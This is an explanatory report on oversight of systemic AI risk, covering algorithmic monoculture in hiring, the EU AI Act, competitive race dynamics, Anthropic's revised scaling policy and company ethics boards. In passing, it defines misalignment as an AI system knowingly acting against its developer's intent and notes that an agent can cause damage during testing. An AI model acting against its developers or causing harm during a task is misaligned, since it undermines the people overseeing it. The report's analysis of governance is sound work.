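# Institutions for ethical advice and oversight on systemic risk from AI development

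## What systemic risk from AI is, and what kinds of body could deal with it

Systemic risk from AI is the risk of widespread harm caused by the interaction of many companies, AI models and users, rather than the fault of any one of them. The idea comes from finance, where regulators learned to watch the whole banking system as well as each bank. Researchers began to apply it to AI in the late 2010s, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term in a narrower sense. The bodies that might deal with such risk range from advice services for engineers to regulators who can take a model off the market.

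For example, suppose five employers each screen applicants with software that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the tools make their mistakes independently, a good candidate who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1^5) of being rejected by every one. If all five employers use the same model, and it makes the same mistake about the same person every time, that chance rises to 1 in 10. An employer that checked its own error rate would find 10% in both cases.

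The total number of mistakes has not changed either. If 100,000 good candidates apply to all five employers, the employers issue 50,000 wrongful rejections in both cases. With independent tools, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected, most of them by only one employer, whereas with the shared model 10,000 people are wrongly rejected by all five.

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call the situation algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that take turns, in random order, hiring the remaining candidate they rank highest. Each firm can use a ranking from a single vendor or its own, less accurate judgement. They showed that the vendor's ranking can be the better choice for each firm even when the firms would hire better people overall if they all used their own judgement.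 *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesised that the more components deployed systems share, the more people will be failed by every system.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened about 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play short online games, a model scores the results, and employers usually drop anyone the model does not recommend. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. By a rough calculation from the average rejection rate of 41.8%, ten independent decisions would all be rejections for about one applicant in 6,000. One likely reason for the gap is that pymetrics keeps a person's game results for 330 days and feeds them to every model that scores that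 person.

The team then ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There the share of applicants whom everyone turned down matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the economists had deliberately made their invented applicants equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ, and some may have been a poor match for all ten jobs. The study shows that refusals are concentrated on the same people when one vendor screens them, but not how many of those refusals were mistakes, because the pymetrics records do not show who would have done the work well. The vendor's models also did not shut anyone out completely. When pymetrics ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. In a more realistic simulation,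 people needed to send 25 applications to bring their chance of being refused by every employer below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Raghavan has since co-written the main objection to the hiring example. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whichever algorithms the firms use. If all firms rank candidates identically, one firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. The five-employer calculation gives a different result only because it assumes that each employer hires everyone above a fixed score, which means assuming there are more jobs when the tools differ. Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection stronger, that using a single algorithm loses the variety of judgement that several would provide.

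They are right about the number of jobs, but their objection may not account for repetition. A person whom a shared model underrates is likely to get the same low rating in the next round of applications. The objection is also weaker where the number of places is not fixed. A lender can approve everyone whose score meets a threshold, and a flaw in widely used software can expose every company that runs it on the same day.

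### Accidents, misuse and structure

Discussions of harm from AI used to sort its causes into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a system for an unethical purpose, such as faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm and to one agent who could have prevented it. They added a third category, structural causes, for the incentives and circumstances that shape people's decisions earlier on. For instance, if AI made it easier to track nuclear submarines, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even though no AI system had malfunctioned or been misused.

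Their test is to imagine a change in one agent's behaviour and ask whether the risk would fall. If it would stay much the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to explain the steepness of the slope than the event that set it off.

The causes can also overlap in one event. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that if it was oversensitive, the car would look bad next to competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that better engineers might have helped, but they argue that the pressure would have remained.

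The test gives a mixed result for the five employers. A single employer could do a great deal by switching to an independent tool, which would cut a good candidate's chance of rejection by all five from one in ten to one in a hundred. But that employer would gain nothing, since its own error rate would still be 10%. It also cannot see whom the others reject. Only the vendor holds records across employers, and Bommasani and colleagues needed its agreement to study them. This is one reason to doubt that firms and their employees can carry the responsibility alone.

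Structural harm existed before AI. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes a case from medicine in which nobody had behaved unethically. Reviewers hesitated over a study showing that antibiotics eased the symptoms of a certain disease, because publishing it might have led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics and so increased resistance to them.

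Later classifications kept this category but changed the others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates misuse, mistakes, misalignment (where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and structural risks (where no single agent is at fault). DeepMind's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, reasoning that structural risks often each need a tailored approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks", meaning those that come from widespread deployment across society and the economy.

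### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

That last usage is close to the one in finance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares it to the 2008 financial crisis, in which many institutions made choices that were reasonable for each of them but together threatened the whole system. From here on, "systemic risk" means risk that arises from how the parts of a system interact.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of the capabilities of individual models. According to the European Commission's online text of the definitions, *Article 3*, it is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread along the value chain and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. "High-impact" capabilities are those that match or exceed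 those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide to designate a model, including after an alert from a scientific panel.

A risk can be systemic in either sense without being systemic in the other. If one criminal builds a chemical weapon with the help of one frontier model, the harm comes from plain misuse, but the danger still falls under the Act's definition. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on how to reduce systemic risks in the Act's sense. It covered four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes;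 and harmful bias and discrimination. Conversely, a small classifier like those of pymetrics can link the decisions of 156 employers while staying far below the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview puts CV-sorting software in a separate class, "high-risk" systems. The rules for stand-alone systems in that class will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

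Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act's definition is too narrow. They say decades of research on finance traced systemic risk to interactions, and that a small system deep inside critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge model that few institutions depend on. They would look for the risk at four levels: one model that everybody adopts, several models that fail together, models inside large platforms, and models inside institutions such as courts or banks. However, the legal definition lets a regulator identify a particular model and its provider, whereas an interaction among 156 employers has no owner for the regulator to contact.

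Some dangers fit both meanings. In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which watches over the stability of the EU's financial system, issued a warning about frontier AI models that can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks within minutes or hours, when human experts had needed days or weeks. The threat comes from the models' capability, and it can spread between banks because they depend on the same software and the same few suppliers. Banks may also have to choose between leaving flaws open and installing patches without proper testing, which can cause outages. The Board concluded that defence by single entities "would be insufficient".

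The Act's definition is in force, and the amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (EUR-Lex), changed other definitions in Article 3 but not this one. The rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

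### Five things a body can do

A body above the level of individual firms can do five things. The discussion below first covers how much firms and their own staff can do, then takes the five in turn.

- It can advise. A practitioner, meaning a person who builds, tests or decides on AI systems, brings it a question and gets an answer that binds nobody, much as a doctor with a hard case can turn to a hospital's ethics consultant.
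- It can review. A project must pass its examination before anyone funds, runs or publishes the work; the reviewers of the antibiotics study had to make a judgement of this kind.
- It can warn. It tells governments and other authorities about a danger that spreads beyond any one firm, as the European Systemic Risk Board did in June 2026.
- It can set standards. It writes the requirements by which others test products or companies; European standards organisations do this for the AI Act at the Commission's request.
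- It can inspect. It examines companies and their models itself, sometimes with power to punish: the Commission can now evaluate a general-purpose model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.

One institution may do several of these tasks, and the tasks depend on one another. An adviser would learn of the problem in the hiring example only if somebody at the vendor noticed it and asked. An inspector could demand the vendor's records but would still need a standard for what to count. US guidance on discrimination treats a hiring process as suspect when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. No racial group fell below that threshold when the rates were averaged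 over all of pymetrics' customers. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of the positions they could test failed for Black applicants. Both methods compare groups, so neither would identify an individual whom every employer had rejected.

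## Why firms and employees cannot carry the responsibility alone

Experts put the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the top of the list when asked who should deal with the risks of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts rated only the ones they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

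The experts scored seven kinds of actor on each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI got a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI got 2 or 3 on most, although the experts judged them and users to be the most vulnerable.

There is a good case for putting developers first, because they choose the design and can build in safeguards that reduce several dangers at once, whereas a customer who finds a dangerous capability after release can do little about it. But rating developers "most responsible" does not make them solely responsible. The experts scored each actor separately, and governments, regulators and standards bodies also got medians of 4 or 5 on most risks. The scale also combined how far an actor ought to lead, how able it is to help, and how much it contributes to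 the harm, so a developer could get a 5 for causing a risk that it could not remove by itself.

The panel also counted competition between developers among the five most severe risks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were, and about 7% if they took pragmatic measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures are opinions from a panel that included volunteers and was 79% European or North American by location, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Even so, the panel held developers highly responsible and thought that competition could stop them from acting on that responsibility. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers will not be enough.

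### Harm without a culprit

One reason is that some harms have no culprit. The usual response to harmful AI is to improve the technology and hold somebody accountable when it does damage. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues, who described the antibiotics case, call this the "agency" approach and consider it necessary but too narrow. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used personal data to aim messages at voters. The public and regulators concentrated on the illegal sharing of data, which left other campaigns free to target voters with AI in the same way, as long as they got their data lawfully.

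Their main example is a hypothetical company that builds an AI model to predict harvests. The model predicts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows 10% of the world's maize, a loss of 2% of world output. Governments could use the warning to protect the soil and secure food supplies. But growers might hoard maize in the hope of higher prices, and exporting countries might ban exports, as some large maize exporters did in 2008. Prices could then jump, which would hurt the world's roughly 820 million food-insecure people most. In another version, a powerful country learns that its farmland will degrade faster than its weaker neighbour's, which gives it a reason to seize the neighbour's land. In both versions the forecast is accurate and the company has done nothing wrong by making it.

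The paper suggests that the company could share the forecast only with suitable organisations and on set conditions, rather than simply sell it to the highest bidder. It could also work with the regulators who monitor food prices, and consult social scientists and policymakers. These steps would help, but a private firm would still decide who hears about a food shortage first, and whoever hears first can trade on it. If a second company had similar data, the first could not contain the forecast. The measures that would protect people most, such as grain reserves and agreements not to ban exports, are for governments to take. The paper's account of the 2008 food crisis supports this. Speculation, demand for biofuels, low stocks and weak investment in farming mattered more than the climate, and better technology could not have prevented the crisis.

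One weakness of the example is that five years' notice might calm the market. Farmers elsewhere would have time to plant more maize, and a 2% shortfall may do less damage if everyone expects it. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues show how an accurate and lawful product could set off serious harm, but they do not model prices, so they do not show how likely that harm is.

They propose several remedies, which they describe as preliminary:

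- Codes of ethics should cover structural risks as well as individual conduct, and should be the same in every country so that companies cannot shop around for the easiest one.
- Specialists from different disciplines should write the guidelines together and turn them into policy, through a democratic process.
- Independent regulators and liability laws should back the rules up, and companies should set up ethics committees and carry out thorough risk assessments.
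- Governments should learn from the control of nuclear weapons and from financial regulation, and AI researchers from a proposal to make medical editors responsible for the wider effects of what they publish.

Liability law is poorly suited to this problem. Even strict liability, which does not require fault, requires a harm that a court can trace to one defendant, and in the maize case the harm passes through thousands of growers, traders and governments. Regulators and risk assessments are more promising because they can work even when no one is to blame. The forecaster still has a limited duty, because it has information that the managers of food reserves need and can share it with them.

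### The employee's dilemma

Often somebody inside a company sees a harm coming. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes developers who discover that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting it might make the product perform worse. They tell their managers, who may be indifferent or even threaten to replace them. The example combines conversations the three researchers had at conferences with developers who asked whether to risk their jobs over such problems. It shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

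AI development has been described as a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, though everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Society wants ethical AI. The company wants profit and has to survive in its market. The developer, as a member of society, also wants ethical AI, but wants first of all to keep their job. A developer who refuses to do the work may lose the job, and if the company then hires someone more willing, the product comes out anyway. Employing an ethicist on the team does not solve this, because the ethicist is an employee too.

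Strümke and colleagues propose making AI development a licensed profession, like medicine. A doctor can refuse an unethical order partly because a public code of ethics supports the refusal and partly because the next doctor would probably refuse too. Everyone who develops medium-risk or high-risk AI would need a licence. National associations would register developers and write their code of ethics, and a developer who behaved unethically could lose the licence.

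They also claim that this would solve the problem for companies. An ethical company also faces a social dilemma, because it risks losing ground to less scrupulous competitors. But if no company could find developers willing to do unethical work, none could gain an advantage by ordering it. They therefore argue that the dilemma has to be solved at the level of individual developers, and that rules imposed on companies would mostly lead them to look for loopholes. They accept that legislation is also needed and that the effect of licensing is uncertain.

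The claim about companies holds only if nearly every developer refuses. A company needs only one team, which it could recruit in a country without licences or employ under another job title. Strümke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who counts as an AI developer, since the work involves people from many disciplines, some of whom already belong to other professions. AI companies are also preparing for models that could do the work of whole research teams, and a licensing board could not discipline a model by revoking its licence. A code can also help only with harms that developers can see. An engineer at one of the five employers in the earlier hiring example would see an ordinary error rate of 10% and have no reason to refuse the work.

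Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that medicine is a good model in the first place. He points to four differences:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. Private AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies' main duty is to shareholders.
- Medicine has had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often in response to scandals. AI developers come from many backgrounds and have no such shared history.
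- Hospitals and medical societies have tested ways of turning principles into everyday decisions, such as ethics committees and the study of precedents. AI companies have few proven methods.
- A doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the right to practise. The main computing associations can only expel a member, who can then carry on working.

He also cites evidence that codes do little by themselves. One study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code had hardly any effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis across occupations found that merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

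Mittelstadt concludes that AI ethics should shift its attention from individual professionals to organisations. He argues that developers will always be limited by their employers, and that talk of unethical individuals distracts from unethical business models. He still recommends licensing developers of high-risk systems, beginning with cases such as facial recognition for the police. He disagrees with Strümke and colleagues mainly over whether ethical employees can make their companies ethical, and the research on codes supports his view. Employees probably need their organisation's support before a code can protect them. Ethics boards and whistleblower protection laws can provide some of that support, but even a company that fully supported its staff would still face pressure from competitors.

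### Two games between companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how competition can make a company less careful than it would like to be. Careful development means more testing, more research and sometimes a delay. If the first company to release a product gains a lasting advantage, a delay may cost the others more than they will ever recover. A company that saves time by cutting safety work improves its own chance of coming first and reduces everyone else's, so the others have a reason to make cuts too.

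Drug companies also want to reach the market early, but they do not race in the same way as AI companies. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm that unsafe products cause. AI companies face less of this pressure, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

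The argument assumes that coming first is at least moderately valuable, which may be false. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues say that they are analysing the more pessimistic scenarios.

How much an outside body can do depends on what the companies stand to gain and lose. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between being careful and being fast. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for most of what follows.

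**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being careful. So A does better by being fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both are fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

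**Assurance game**

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from being careful and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from being fast. Being fast always gives A exactly 1 more, however much A trusts B. An adviser therefore would not change A's choice by truthfully telling A that B was careful, or that both would be better off being careful.

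In the assurance game, A can expect 1 + 3*p* from being careful and 2 + *p* from being fast, where *p* is the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will be careful, A should be fast (2.4 against 2.2). If a trusted inspector's information raises that estimate to 60%, A should be careful (2.8 against 2.6), even though the inspector has no power to punish anyone.

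Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for being fast would make careful the better choice in every case. A weaker measure could also work if firms had information about their competitors. If liability law cut the reward for being fast against a careful competitor from 4 to 2.5 and left the other payoffs unchanged, the dilemma would become an assurance game, in which A would prefer to be careful whenever *p* was above two thirds.

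Repetition can have a similar effect, as Askell and colleagues point out. Suppose each company is careful until the other cheats, then fast in every later round. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Staying careful is then worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But each company has to be able to see whether the other has cheated. Very rapid progress could also undermine the arrangement, because a company that expects a decisive lead has less reason to fear the next round.

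It is hard to tell which game AI companies are playing. A company that calls for regulation of the whole industry could be in either game, because in both tables two careful companies do better than two fast ones. Promises are also weak evidence, because in both games A gains if B is careful, whatever A does, so A has a reason to persuade B to trust it. Better evidence would come from what a company does once it knows that its competitors are careful. If it adopts costly safeguards, it is behaving as in an assurance game, and if it uses the opportunity to pull ahead, it is in a prisoner's dilemma. What a company does with a clear lead is a similar test, because it can then slow down without being overtaken.

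### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

The closest thing to a real test so far involves Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it became the first AI company to publish a policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. It promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if necessary, even if its competitors did not.

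On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will maintain whatever others do from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it no longer commits to adopting alone. The company keeps its existing protections, including those against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

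In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) described three further problems:

- Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had acted slowly, and politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
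- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The new policy also includes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it can. It will also delay while it has a clear lead. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay its models.

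These are roughly the promises of a company in an assurance game, but the condition about competitors is hard to meet because it covers all of them. If six competitors each independently had a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all six were careful would be only 53%. Even one competitor with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma would lead every company to move fast, because it would do so regardless of the others, and they, knowing this, would do better to move fast as well.

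Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, seems to expect something like this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay, he writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and finds it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down too. This is gloomier than the policy, which attributes the difficulty to a collective action problem that might be solved. He also thinks the old policy created bad incentives. Reaching the higher thresholds would have required safeguards that he saw no way to build in time without pausing, possibly for years, and he felt that this put pressure on the company's judgement of the risks.

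What companies have done so far fits both games. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first policy, and that some companies added filters like its own against biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. In an assurance game, one would expect companies to copy a competitor's caution. However, publishing frameworks requires little sacrifice, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require them.

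Companies have also followed one another in dropping restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, and that they gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. They may have done so because each doubted that the others would keep their bans (an assurance game), because each stood to gain by dropping its ban whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma), or simply because they wanted the contracts.

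Critics mainly reply that Anthropic broke its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Another said people had made career decisions because of the policy. A third objection was that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on such a promise, and that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal. Anthropic lists three more versions from April and May 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some observers now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

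The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that since its second version the policy had contained a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. In their account, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. This matters in an assurance game, because if every company waits for proof that the others are careful, none will slow down, even though all would prefer to be careful.

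Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they say that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Some of the LessWrong critics went further, arguing that the company treats the lack of political will as a given when it could help to change it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

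Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would achieve little if the rest carried on, though it might have alarmed governments into acting. The critics are right that a promise is of little use to competitors if the company can withdraw it. In the assurance game, such a promise hardly raises *p*. One firm cannot solve either problem alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators.

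Anthropic's policy likewise concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case for their systems and whether that case is good enough. For now, Anthropic publishes a report on its own risks every three to six months. It requires an outside review only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Its promise to match careful competitors also depends on strong evidence about each of them, but it has no right to inspect them.

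## What company ethics boards and employee channels can do

An ethics board is a standing group that a company sets up to advise on or decide ethical questions about its work. A good board lets employees raise concerns with someone other than the manager who wants to release the product, and it can delay a decision the company is rushing. Much of its effectiveness depends on choices the company makes before the board first meets, which *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sorts into responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources.

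### Designing a board

An ethics board could take on up to six jobs: advising the company's directors, overseeing the release of models and research, helping to assess risks, reviewing the company's risk management, interpreting its ethical principles, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues regard the decision to release a model as one of the most important points for reducing risk, so a board with no say over releases loses much of its potential value.

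An external ethics board is more independent than an internal one but knows less about the company. It is a separate legal entity, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding. Even then, a company that ignores a decision is liable at most for breach of contract. The board also sees only public information and whatever the company decides to share. An internal board consists of employees, who know how the company works and whom to ask. But senior managers can dissolve it at will, and its members have no more protection than any other employee.

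Most boards have 10 to 20 members, and none of the external ones seems to require full-time work. Part-time members can comment on a policy but would struggle to check a complicated risk assessment. Voting rules also matter, because a board that needs a very large majority will tend to do nothing. A board that can meet only when the company asks cannot respond to an emergency.

A company that pays its ethics board directly can use the payments as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect arrangement such as a trust. It is harder for the board to get good information, because the company can delay documents or bury the important part in a long one. They advise boards to compare several sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees.

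This advice is based on reasoning and a few examples. Schuett and colleagues did not measure which designs reduce harm. They describe ethics boards as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other work. They also focus on accidents and misuse, which leaves out most systemic risk.

### Google, Axon and Meta

Three companies have tried boards made up of outsiders, with very different results.

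| | Google's council | Axon's board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| **Binding decisions** | None | None | On individual posts |
| **Outcome** | Closed after a week | Nine members resigned after three years | Still operating after six years |

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google had planned four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions, but it shut the council down within a week, before anyone could see whether it would take the council's advice. Schuett and colleagues conclude that companies should usually leave the first appointments to a committee with enough time and expertise.

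Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board that worked for three years. The board held two official meetings a year, published two annual reports and had research support from an outside group, the Policing Project. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The board had no power to make Axon consult it on the company's most controversial project. Resigning drew public attention, but members could do it only once, and it effectively ended the board. Axon then created a new council that comments on a limited number of products.

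Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In an interview with Lawfare, Kenji Yoshino, a law professor on the Board, compared its work to that of a constitutional court. The Board first checks whether a decision follows Meta's published rules, which he likened to statutes, and it also applies international human rights law.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust, which it funds several years in advance. The trust funds a company that contracts with the Board's members. The budget was about $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues described it. This makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board for one unwelcome ruling. However, Meta appoints the trustees and decides whether to add money when the trust runs low. Meta has since added more, according to a statement from the Board.

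The Oversight Board's power over Meta is narrow. Its decisions on individual pieces of content are binding, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations, as the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) explains. This is close to an act-or-explain rule, which requires the recipient of a recommendation to follow it or give reasons for not doing so. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) says that, by Meta's count, the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. That number doesn't measure the Board's influence, because a response can be a refusal.

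Members of the Board now say AI developers can learn from their experience. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) made this case in July in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. In September, Suzanne Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) assessed what effective AI oversight would require. Her title alludes to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Meta similarly bound itself through the Board's trust and contract, giving up some money and authority before it knew which rulings it would dislike.

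On 1 October the Oversight Board published an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the Board asked that an oversight body have a diverse membership, not work in isolation, and be independent of the companies it oversees.

The Board only partly meets the last condition, because the company it judges funds it. Its members also have an interest in seeing their model of oversight spread. Still, its survival is some evidence that binding decisions and funding agreed in advance help a board last. The boards at Google and Axon did not have these in the same form.

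Meta's Oversight Board usually rules after Meta has acted, an approach that would not transfer well to AI companies. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and an AI agent can do damage during a test, before any release. A board for an AI company would therefore need authority over decisions before the company carries them out. OpenAI's board of directors has a committee with this authority, which can stop a release over safety concerns. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* called the committee "(almost)" independent.

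### What the safety frameworks promise

Few companies have written such arrangements into safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a reason for each score.

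Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined best was widest for governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. This is encouraging in one respect, because better governance needs no scientific breakthrough and companies could borrow practices from one another or from older industries.

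Scores for independent checks were particularly low:

- Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees risk. Both got 90%.
- Microsoft had the highest score for independent internal audit, at 50%, and seven companies got zero. Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls and report to its directors, rather than to the managers whose work they check.
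- The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic got 75%, and no other company got more than 25%.

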